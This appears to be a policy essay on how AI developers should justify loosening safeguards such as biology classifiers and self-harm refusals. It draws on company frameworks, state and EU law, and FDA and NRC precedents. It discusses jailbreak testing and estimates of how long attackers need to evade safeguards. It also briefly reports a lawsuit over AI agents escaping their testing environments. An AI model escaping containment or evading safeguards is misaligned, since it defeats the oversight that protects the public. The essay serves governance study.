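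Critics objected mainly to the loss of the pause commitment. Williams and Freund think losing it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted much more attention than publishing a worrying report. They also fear that other companies will cite the change to justify weakening their own commitments. Some people felt misled because Anthropic had let them believe the old promise was firmer than it was.

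In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) replied that some of the old requirements might be impossible for one company to meet alone, and that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, it had supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such trials end. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also thought the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

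That last argument is good, and it applies to drug companies too. A manufacturer that must keep a costly restriction whenever it finds a danger has a reason not to look for dangers. But drug regulators deal with this by ordering studies and setting deadlines, while keeping the restriction mandatory.

Anthropic instead discloses more. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which covers all its public models and explains its decisions to proceed. If a decision depends partly on the model adding little risk beyond what rivals have already created, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. The Trust is separate from ordinary shareholders and helps choose the board. Outside review is compulsory only when the company has heavily redacted the report on an extremely capable model. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request a review and must approve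 the reviewers.

Williams and Freund became more favourable because they thought honest limits were better than promises the company would not keep. They still describe Anthropic as "grading its own homework". The reports would be most useful for assessing a relaxation if they gave before-and-after results for each safeguard. A judgement about overall risk every few months could hide several changes that partly cancel out.

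### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

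- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI stays "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are the closest thing in an AI company's policy to the adequate rationale required to change a REMS. They are stricter in one respect, because the company has to address the added risk directly. But the change can take effect without anyone outside the company accepting the rationale.

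Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) stressed the conditions, and the framework presents the last condition as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. That condition stops OpenAI from matching its least careful rival, but OpenAI need only be slightly more careful. If the rival blocks 50% of harmful requests, OpenAI could satisfy the condition by blocking 51%.

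The condition on overall risk therefore has to be the main limit, and it depends on what "meaningfully" means. Suppose five companies each treat a 10% rise in risk as too small to matter. If each in turn raises the risk by 10% from the level the previous company left, the total risk rises by about 61%.

The clause also treats competitors differently from drug law. The restrictions in a REMS have to be in line with those on other drugs with similar risks, but the FDA applies that test to all of them, so one manufacturer can't loosen its programme just because another is careless.

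### Who makes OpenAI's decisions

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone they choose, makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one year at a time. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

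OpenAI's framework can apply to a change in a single safeguard. It covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, if they mean the earlier report on the model's safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Its examples are releasing the model's weights, allowing customers to retrain it and adding major features. Loosening a biology classifier could qualify, but the advisory group decides unclear cases, so the public might never learn that the group had considered the question.

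In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, its highest danger level, for which it had not yet specified adequate safeguards. On August 18, 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework after concluding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and two weeks later it confirmed that Astra had. A company that writes a standard when it already has the model has an obvious reason to write one the model can pass.

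OpenAI has sometimes decided against its commercial interest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. But outsiders have trouble confirming even basic facts about how OpenAI makes these decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

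### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the most advanced training runs. By November, according to EconoTimes' account of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, models and their safeguards had to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release.

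Those reviews are tied to a model's progress towards release. If OpenAI loosens a classifier two months after release, the model doesn't move to a new stage, so the rule as described would not clearly require another review. Safety cases would suit relaxations well, though. If one depends on the claim that a classifier stops 98% of harmful requests, anyone who loosens the classifier has to rewrite that part of the argument and check whether the conclusion still holds.

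Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a critical capability level also needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before release. The company can revise both the safety case and the safeguards afterwards. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind recommended certain safeguards for the whole industry, but warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what other developers did. This is a looser commitment than OpenAI's, which sets conditions for lowering a requirement.

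### What the law requires

Several laws now regulate the most advanced AI developers, but none makes them get approval before loosening a safeguard.

| Law | What it covers | Does loosening one safeguard trigger a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's overall framework, and reports on new or substantially modified models | Only if it changes the framework materially, breaks it, or counts as a substantial modification of the model |
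| New York's RAISE Act | The overall framework and serious incidents | Not by itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Not by itself, though an auditor may examine it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The overall framework and a report on each model | Yes, if it seriously undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. The framework must explain how the developer decides what counts as substantially modified, so the developer has a good deal of control over whether loosening a classifier requires a report.

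A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company that has promised a particular safeguard therefore can't lawfully drop it without first changing the framework. This also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

New York's law largely follows California's approach. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers.

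The European rules come closest to covering a change to a single safeguard. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a company can sign the code of practice to show how it complies. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, describing its safeguards and the reasons the remaining risk is acceptable. If a deliberate change would materially undermine those reasons, the company must redo the assessment and update the report before making the change available, but it doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to agree.

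Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes how OpenAI applies this. At least every six months, OpenAI reconsiders whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk. Loosening a classifier fits neither example, so the general test of whether a change undermines the report's reasons matters more here. OpenAI makes the first judgement about whether a change meets that test.

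All of these laws focus on extreme harm. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document published in May, also covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm". Allowing erotica in ChatGPT would probably not count as a change to a safeguard under either SB 53 or the framework, even if it harmed many people one at a time.

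Courts may regulate some safeguards directly. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which AI agents escaped their testing environments, and was seeking a court order requiring safeguards. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would presumably need the court's permission to loosen those safeguards.

### Government testers

A government laboratory can use classified information about what attackers are trying to do. OpenAI supports giving such bodies a larger role, and its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments.

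A test before release doesn't cover a safeguard that the developer loosens later, unless the testers repeat it. The testers may also leave it to the company to report their verdict, as with Fable 5's stricter cyber classifier. Governments have their own interests too, because they buy AI models, want their own country's companies to succeed and sometimes have political disputes with those companies. A testing laboratory that reports to a minister may be pressured to approve a model or to find fault with it.

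Testing need not cause a long delay. The government tested that classifier during the 18 days the June export controls were in force. A laboratory with its own set of harmful test requests and permanent access could probably rerun a standard test much faster, but skilled human attackers would still need days.

### Auditors

Auditors can look inside a company instead of relying on what it publishes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They work on site in a secure environment, under protocols that cover disputes, conflicts of interest, "cool off periods" and publication.

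These are the right subjects for the rules, because few organisations can do this work. An assessor that hopes for another invitation, or whose staff hope for jobs at the company, has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI also launched the pilot itself, so the pilot does not solve the problem of a company choosing its own examiner. A regulator could assign auditors instead, or an industry fund could pay them.

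Another weakness of a compliance audit is that it establishes only whether the company followed its policy, so a reckless relaxation can pass if the policy permits it. A third party already checks each year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, which is useful but doesn't establish whether Anthropic's classifiers work.

Annual audits are also slow. In the five months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic announced four significant changes to its cyber or biology safeguards. By the time an annual auditor arrived, the company might have replaced the version that did the damage. Random sampling can also miss bad changes. If a company makes 40 changes in a year and three are bad, an auditor who examines ten at random has about a 59% chance of seeing at least one of the three. Choosing the changes with the greatest potential for harm would work much better, but the auditor needs a complete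 list to choose from.

### Standing advisory panels

A panel of outside experts could question whether relaxing a safeguard is wise, not just whether it follows the rules. OpenAI's well-being council did this when it unanimously opposed the adult mode, but the public learned of its opposition from a newspaper. The objection would have carried more weight if OpenAI had been required to publish it with a reply.

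Copying an FDA committee exactly would be too slow. The clozapine advisers voted 14 months after the FDA announced its re-evaluation. An AI panel would need members on call, with access to the evidence and a deadline of days or weeks. Even then it could handle only a few decisions a year, so somebody would have to choose which ones. If the company chose, it could avoid the panel whenever it expected to lose.

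Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, since some evidence about a biology safeguard has to stay private. A panel could examine it in a closed meeting and still publish the question, the vote, each member's conflicts of interest and a summary of the reasons. The FDA also closes parts of meetings to protect trade secrets. The public would have to trust the panel about the private evidence, so it's important that the company doesn't appoint all the panel's members.

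### Internal audit

Only people inside the company can realistically examine every change before it takes effect. They can see the raw logs, abandoned tests and objections that never reach a public report. They can also work as fast as the engineers, which matters when an attack requires a quick fix.

The weakness of internal reviewers is that they depend on the people they are checking. OpenAI's advisory group would be more independent if the board appointed its members and leadership had to give the board written reasons for overruling them. Board members still have a duty to the company, which has a commercial interest in growth, so this would reduce the conflict without removing it. Confidential channels for staff also help. Anthropic lets employees report possible violations of its policy anonymously, and shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have its regular level of clearance.

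Internal reviewers can also speed up outside checks by keeping a dated record of every change, including the old and new rules, test results, dissenting views and who approved it. A government tester or auditor can then start with the riskiest changes instead of spending weeks working out what happened. The company would still control what goes into the record, so outsiders should compare it with the live system's software logs.

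## A proposed standard, applied to two cases

Drug regulators and AI companies both rely largely on judgement to decide how much evidence is needed to relax a restriction. OpenAI, for example, lists tests for its safeguards in its framework, such as red-teaming and rewards for reported jailbreaks, but does not promise to use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' policies, gave OpenAI 25% for showing in advance that its safeguards would be sufficient.

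The standard proposed here would require the tests and pass marks to be set before a developer asks to relax a safeguard. No regulator or company has adopted it. Its percentages, waiting times and dollar values are judgment calls, and someone who disputes one can change it and keep the rest.

### Four classes of change

The FDA classifies changes to a REMS by their effect on people. An AI developer could classify changes to a safeguard by the worst credible harm and by how much blocked behaviour they would allow. A harm counts as credible unless tests have shown that the model could not contribute to it.

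| Class | Which changes | Proof required | Reviewer | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | Those that let through no request or user the safeguard previously stopped | A dated record | A colleague | None |
| Minor | Those that could cause only repairable harm and release up to 10% of what the safeguard blocks | Tests of both versions, monitoring and a way back | Internal audit | 3 days |
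| Major | Those that could kill or permanently injure individuals, or release more than 10% of what the safeguard blocks | A full evidence file, with the upper bound on added harm below the break-even number | An outside reviewer whom the developer does not choose | 30 days |
| Potentially catastrophic | Those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The same file, plus limits on added and total risk | Government testers and an independent panel | Until both approve, with a target of 60 days |

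A change that fits two classes belongs in the higher one. If a reviewer misses the deadline for a major change, the restriction stays and the reviewer has to explain the delay publicly. A developer could tighten a safeguard at once, without approval, because attackers will not wait for a review.

To measure how much a change releases, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same traffic and count the requests that only the old version blocks. The 10% limit should apply to the total released since the last full review. Otherwise a developer could make five changes in a row, each releasing 9% of the requests still blocked, and release 38% of the original total without ever making a major change.

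A change to a safeguard can belong in the top class because of the safeguard's subject, even if most of the requests it would newly allow are harmless. Narrowing a biology classifier, for example, is initially classed as potentially catastrophic. A question about a blood test does not help anyone build a weapon, but the developer still has to show that the new classifier can distinguish such questions from dangerous ones.

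The limits for that class are modelled on a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide for reactor operators who want to loosen a safety requirement. The NRC will normally consider a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by up to 1 in 100,000 only if the reactor's total yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000. It does not normally consider larger increases, and it applies a looser test to very small ones. The NRC calls these figures indicative and uses its judgement near the boundaries.

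Under the proposed standard, a potentially catastrophic AI change may add a risk of at most 1 catastrophe in 10,000 years, and the model's total risk may be at most 1 in 1,000 years. These limits are ten times looser than the NRC's limits for core damage, but they apply to the upper bound of the risk estimate, while the NRC generally uses the average. The benefits must also exceed the upper bound on harm. These changes need a separate limit on risk because a purely economic test would let a profitable enough product justify almost any danger to people who never agreed to it.

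### The evidence file

For a major or potentially catastrophic change, the file would have ten parts:

1. The harm that the developer wanted the safeguard to stop, and its original reasons for expecting that harm.
2. The safeguard's incremental effect, with an upper bound.
3. The cost to users, including those who gave up or went elsewhere.
4. False alarms and misses for the old and new versions on the same test set.
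5. The results of attacks by outside testers, and the hours they spent.
6. Narrower changes that would give users most of the benefit.
7. The combined effect of this change and all earlier relaxations.
8. Monitoring that would detect harm at least as well as before.
9. Restoration triggers, and the results of a rehearsal in which the developer put the old restriction back.
10. The reviewer's decision, published with reasons and a review date.

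A minor change would need only parts 4, 8 and 9. If a developer can't estimate the incremental effect, it should assume that the safeguard prevents all the harm that the blocked requests could cause. This assumption is often far too pessimistic, but it gives the developer a reason to find out the actual effect.

Several parts of this standard have precedents at the NRC. The NRC expects an operator to consider why a requirement exists before asking to drop it, and to justify the methods and data it uses. When the estimated risk is close to a limit, the operator should discuss whether it could make the change with less added risk. An operator may combine related changes in one request, but it may not use a lower risk from unlikely events to offset a higher risk from likely ones. Likewise, a chatbot developer should not use better protection against a rare kind of attack to offset more frequent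 scams.

The attack tests need careful design. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need the model to answer. Testers then try to get the answers, and the developer records how many they have obtained over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer). The testers earn large sums for succeeding and own no shares in the company. When the system would have banned a tester's account, the tester continues, but the developer adds to the recorded time however long a real attacker would need to get a new account.

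Outsiders should also test safeguards that nobody is trying to defeat. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on a safeguard that had not worked as intended. If a developer relaxes one safeguard because a second is supposed to catch the remaining danger, someone independent should check that the second one works.

The developer could publish as quickly as the FDA, which aims to post a modified REMS within three days of approving it, according to its guidance on REMS changes. The published version should include error rates, hours of testing and dissenting views, but not the dangerous test questions.

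### Review dates and changes approved in advance

These requirements apply when a developer asks to loosen something. On their own, they would leave every other restriction in place indefinitely, so developers also need a duty to re-examine existing safeguards. Each safeguard would get a review date when it starts:

- after six months if it guards against repairable harm
- after a year if it guards against death or permanent injury to individuals
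- after a year or with each new model, whichever comes first, if it guards against a catastrophe

The review would use the same evidence file. If the developer missed the date, a safeguard against repairable harm would lapse. Other safeguards would stay, but the developer would have 90 days to publish a plan for collecting the missing evidence. The NRC expects operators to use the same analysis to identify requirements to strengthen, and an AI review should do this too.

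Approval to relax a safeguard should also expire, because attackers keep learning. To renew it, the developer would have to repeat the attack tests with current methods. In *SAGE*, a control system for AI models proposed by Eslamimehr (2026), each release has a signed file that contains its test results, unresolved findings, monitoring, rollback plan, approval and expiry date.

A fast route for routine changes would work like the FDA's predetermined change control plans. The developer could make any change within an approved range on the day the change passed the agreed tests.

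Two details of the FDA's approach would prevent abuse. If a changed device fails to meet a pass mark in the manufacturer's plan, the change departs from the plan, and selling the device is generally unlawful. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device by comparing it with one that has a plan, it must use the version from before the plan's changes. AI developers should likewise compare each new classifier with the one the reviewer originally approved. If the plan allows the miss rate to rise by one percentage point, that then limits the total increase across all changes, not the increase from each change.

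The NRC also sensibly requires operators that approve their own changes to treat its risk limits as firm, although the NRC itself has discretion near the boundary. A developer on the fast route should have no discretion either, because it would be judging its own case.

### A request to let a chatbot discuss self-harm

An invented chatbot has 200 million weekly users. Whenever someone mentions self-harm, it gives a crisis line number and refuses to continue. Each week, 300,000 of its users would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent if the rate matched the one given for ChatGPT in Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025). The refusals also affect people in recovery, worried parents, bereaved relatives and student nurses.

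The developer wants the chatbot to discuss self-harm supportively with adults while still refusing to describe methods. The old restriction would still apply to minors. A bad answer could contribute to a death, but a single incident would not kill dozens of people, so the change counts as major.

About 8 million adults a year run into the restriction. If supportive answers are worth $50 a year to each of them, the total benefit is $400 million. The developer counts deaths and injuries that need a hospital stay, and puts the average loss at $500,000 per case. The break-even number, which is the most harm the benefits could justify, is then 800 extra cases a year, or 1 for every 10,000 adults affected. The developer should hope that cases fall instead, since a flat refusal may itself make someone in distress feel worse.

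Before exposing anyone to the new version, the developer tests both versions on 4,000 conversations that clinicians have labelled.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless conversations refused | 1,900 of 2,000 | 200 of 2,000 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 10 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 |

The upper bound on the increase in misses is about 0.95 percentage points, just under the 1-point limit that the developer and the reviewer set beforehand. These figures help compare the versions but don't predict errors in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its own mental health tests around cases its models handled badly, so the error rates did not represent average traffic.

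Outside testers then pose as users who want to learn methods, often over several conversations. They succeed in 3 of 300 attempts against the old version and 4 of 300 against the new one. Three hundred attempts per version are too few to rule out a modest increase in the success rate, so the developer also looks for a narrower change.

The invented chatbot's developer decides to keep the old response for adults who appear to be in immediate danger, judging by their earlier messages as well as the latest one. OpenAI has tried something similar with its safety summaries. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers with and without the summaries. If the invented chatbot gets a similar result, the narrower safeguard does little to worsen answers for ordinary users.

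None of this shows what happens to people after they close the chatbot, so the reviewer approves a randomised trial. Adults who run into the restriction can agree to let an independent institute check their hospital records. The institute then assigns each volunteer's account to one version or the other. Suppose 5 in 10,000 of these adults die or are hospitalised because of self-harm within 90 days under the old version. With a non-inferiority margin of 1 in 10,000, the trial needs about 618,000 people per group. If 30% of those eligible agree, it takes a little over nine months, including the final 90 days of follow-up.

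The trial has to include people in distress, because the restriction exists mainly for them. Including them is defensible because nobody knows which version is safer, both versions offer the crisis line, and an outside board can stop the trial. Still, if the new version raised the rate by the full margin, about 62 more people in the trial would be seriously hurt or die.

Suppose the final count is 310 cases with the old version and 298 with the new one. The best estimate is a small fall, but the upper bound is an increase of about 0.46 in 10,000, or 370 cases a year among all 8 million adults. This is below 800, so the request passes.

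But most of those cases are hospital stays. If 14 people died with the old version and 15 with the new one, the data are compatible with about 130 extra deaths a year. A cautious reviewer could reasonably ask for a larger trial. The proposed standard would instead allow a staged release, because the new version passed on the main outcome and the old restriction's effect on deaths is also unknown.

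The developer starts with 10% of adults. The institute keeps checking volunteers' records, so monitoring is much better than it was before the trial. In the first stage, the institute follows 200,000 volunteers and expects about 100 cases in 90 days. If it counts 120 or more, the developer restores the old restriction. There is about a 3% chance of reaching that threshold by chance if harm has not increased, and about a 96% chance if the new version raises harm by 40%. The developer has rehearsed switching back and can do so within an hour. This is its first relaxation of the safeguard, so there is no earlier relaxation to add to this one. The reviewer publishes the decision and schedules a new review for a year later.

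### A request to loosen a biology classifier

The biology classifier in the earlier table shows how the standard works when nobody can measure the harm. The developer of a frontier model wants to move from the strict setting to the loose one, which would let through about 9,000 more requests a day, 8 of them harmful. The developer added the classifier because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, so the change is potentially catastrophic.

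Blocked users currently get answers from a weaker model. If a better answer is worth $3 on average, the change would produce about $10 million a year in benefits. If a catastrophe causes $10 billion in losses, the change would break even at one extra catastrophe every 1,000 years.

The developer first argues that the classifier adds little because three other layers, each failing 1% of the time in tests, should all fail together only once in a million attempts. Eslamimehr gives a bound for layers that may share a weakness:

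chance that every layer fails ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × (product of the layers' failure rates)

Here γ is an upper limit on the chance of a problem that could defeat all the layers at once, and the failure rates apply when that problem is absent. The three layers in this example learned from similar data, so γ could be substantial. If γ is 0.5%, the bound is about 1 in 200, and more layers of the same kind cannot bring it below 0.5%. The reviewers therefore reject this argument and ask for tests of the whole system.

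Clymer and colleagues offer a way to turn such tests into an estimate of risk. They assume that safeguards protect people by making attackers spend more time. If evading the safeguards takes E weeks, then:

chance of success after t + E weeks with safeguards = chance of success after t weeks without them

The method also requires experts to estimate how many people will try each year and how long they will persist. It covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks on the attempt.

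Suppose the experts' cautious estimate is ten attempts a year, of which eight last 8 weeks and two last 26 weeks. With the unrestricted model, the chance of success is 0.002% after 5 weeks of useful work and rises tenfold every 9 weeks. Outside testers need about 12 weeks to get past the system with the strict classifier and 3 weeks with the loose one.

| | Strict classifier | Loose classifier |
|---|---|---|
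| Useful time in an 8-week attempt | None | 5 weeks |
| Useful time in a 26-week attempt | 14 weeks | 23 weeks |
| Chance that a 26-week attempt succeeds | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Expected catastrophes a year | 0.0004 | 0.0042 |

The request fails because the change would add about 0.0038 catastrophes a year, or one about every 270 years. That is 38 times the proposed limit and nearly four times the break-even number. The total would also exceed the limit of one in 1,000 years.

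Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so reviewers should check whether the verdict holds under other reasonable assumptions. If there were one attempt a year instead of ten, the added risk would be 0.00038, which is below the break-even number but nearly four times the separate limit. Someone who rejected that limit could then approve the request.

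Being able to restore the strict threshold quickly wouldn't justify granting the request. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their example simulation, risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level after a jailbreak defeats all the safeguards, so a month is fast enough. In this case, the estimated risk is too high from the first day. Their argument also relies on the developer keeping its safeguards in place or improving them, so a developer that used it at launch has to revise it before relaxing any of them.

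A narrower request might pass. The developer could exempt questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and keep the strict threshold for everything else. The added risk would stay within the limit only if evading the new system still took at least about 11 weeks. But testers differ greatly in skill. If their times typically vary by four weeks either way, showing that the new system meets this minimum would take about 260 testers for each version, or roughly 120 years of work in total.

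The NRC suggests a more practical approach of designing the change so that the main uncertainties do not affect the decision. The developer could exempt only questions on a fixed list of harmless topics and pay testers to disguise dangerous requests as those questions. If 3,000 varied attempts all fail, the upper bound on the success rate for attacks of that kind is about 1 in 1,000. Biologists would also have to confirm that honest answers on the listed topics give an attacker no useful help. This evidence would be much stronger than a general assurance that the classifier still works, though it would not cover disguises that nobody had thought of.

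The reviewers would publish their refusal, both miss rates and the estimated evasion times. They would also set a date to consider the narrower version. Because this was the first request to loosen the classifier, the strict version remains the baseline for the next request.

### Objections

The 60-day wait applies to the looser safeguard, not to the model, so a developer can still release models monthly with the old safeguard if new tests show that it still works. Developers can also reuse much of the evidence. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that tests of a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, while evidence about monitoring systems lasts longer and evidence about a company's decision-making lasts longest. A developer might therefore repeat the attack tests for each model and update the rest of the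 file once or twice a year.

Some relaxations would still come later than they do now. Anthropic loosened the cyber or biology safeguards on its Fable models three times between early August and early November 2026. Three consecutive 60-day reviews would have taken 180 days. Anthropic could have combined some changes or arranged the fast route for them, but researchers would probably have waited longer for better answers. That delay is a real drawback, but it seems justified for help that could contribute to a catastrophe.

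Small firms will find this evidence harder to get. If checking hospital records costs $10 a person, the self-harm trial costs about $12 million, which is small compared with $400 million in annual benefits. But a firm with 100,000 users would never have enough cases to run such a trial. The firm could rely on the large developer's trial if it used the same model and rules for similar users. It could also hire outside auditors, since Gomez and colleagues consider both shared and fully outsourced audits workable.

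Exempting small firms would be a mistake when the potential harm is severe. The risk to each user doesn't depend on the size of the company, and a thousand exempt firms could together have as many users as a large one. It would be better for governments or industry bodies to pay for shared test sets and publish trial results that any firm can use. Large developers would still have an advantage, because they can afford to be the first to study a change.

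Open-weight rivals, whose models anyone can download and modify, weaken the case for some restrictions. The standard accounts for this by considering only the incremental effect of relaxing a safeguard. In the biology example, suppose a freely available model gave a 26-week attempt a 0.15% chance of success and an 8-week attempt the same chance as the loosely guarded model. Loosening the classifier would then add about 0.001 catastrophes a year instead of 0.0038, which is still ten times the limit. If the free model were as useful to attackers as the loosely guarded one, the classifier would prevent nothing and the developer should drop it.

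No standard for hosted models can stop someone else from publishing dangerous weights. Clymer and colleagues note that society can reduce the harm from misuse, for example by using AI to find and fix software flaws quickly. Such measures protect people whichever model an attacker uses. A developer that wants to publish its own weights would face the strictest review, because it could not restore the safeguards after publication.

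The standard is deliberately biased towards keeping safeguards against catastrophes. For repairable harms, it is biased towards removal once a review date passes, because the safeguard lapses unless the developer defends it. Safeguards against individual deaths and injuries are the most likely to stay too long, since a good trial is expensive and the developer may prefer to keep publishing study plans instead of running one. A regulator could pay for the trial when many users are losing valuable help.

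Strict rules for removing safeguards also discourage developers from adding them. If Anthropic had expected a long review before it could narrow Fable 5's broad biology blocks, it might have delayed the model or started with weaker blocks. The fast route can reduce this problem by letting a developer launch with a broad, provisional safeguard and agree with the reviewer on the narrower version it wants and the tests that version must pass. The developer could then make the change as soon as it had the evidence. This would work only if the reviewer applied the same standard of proof to a developer that wants to launch without the safeguard at all.
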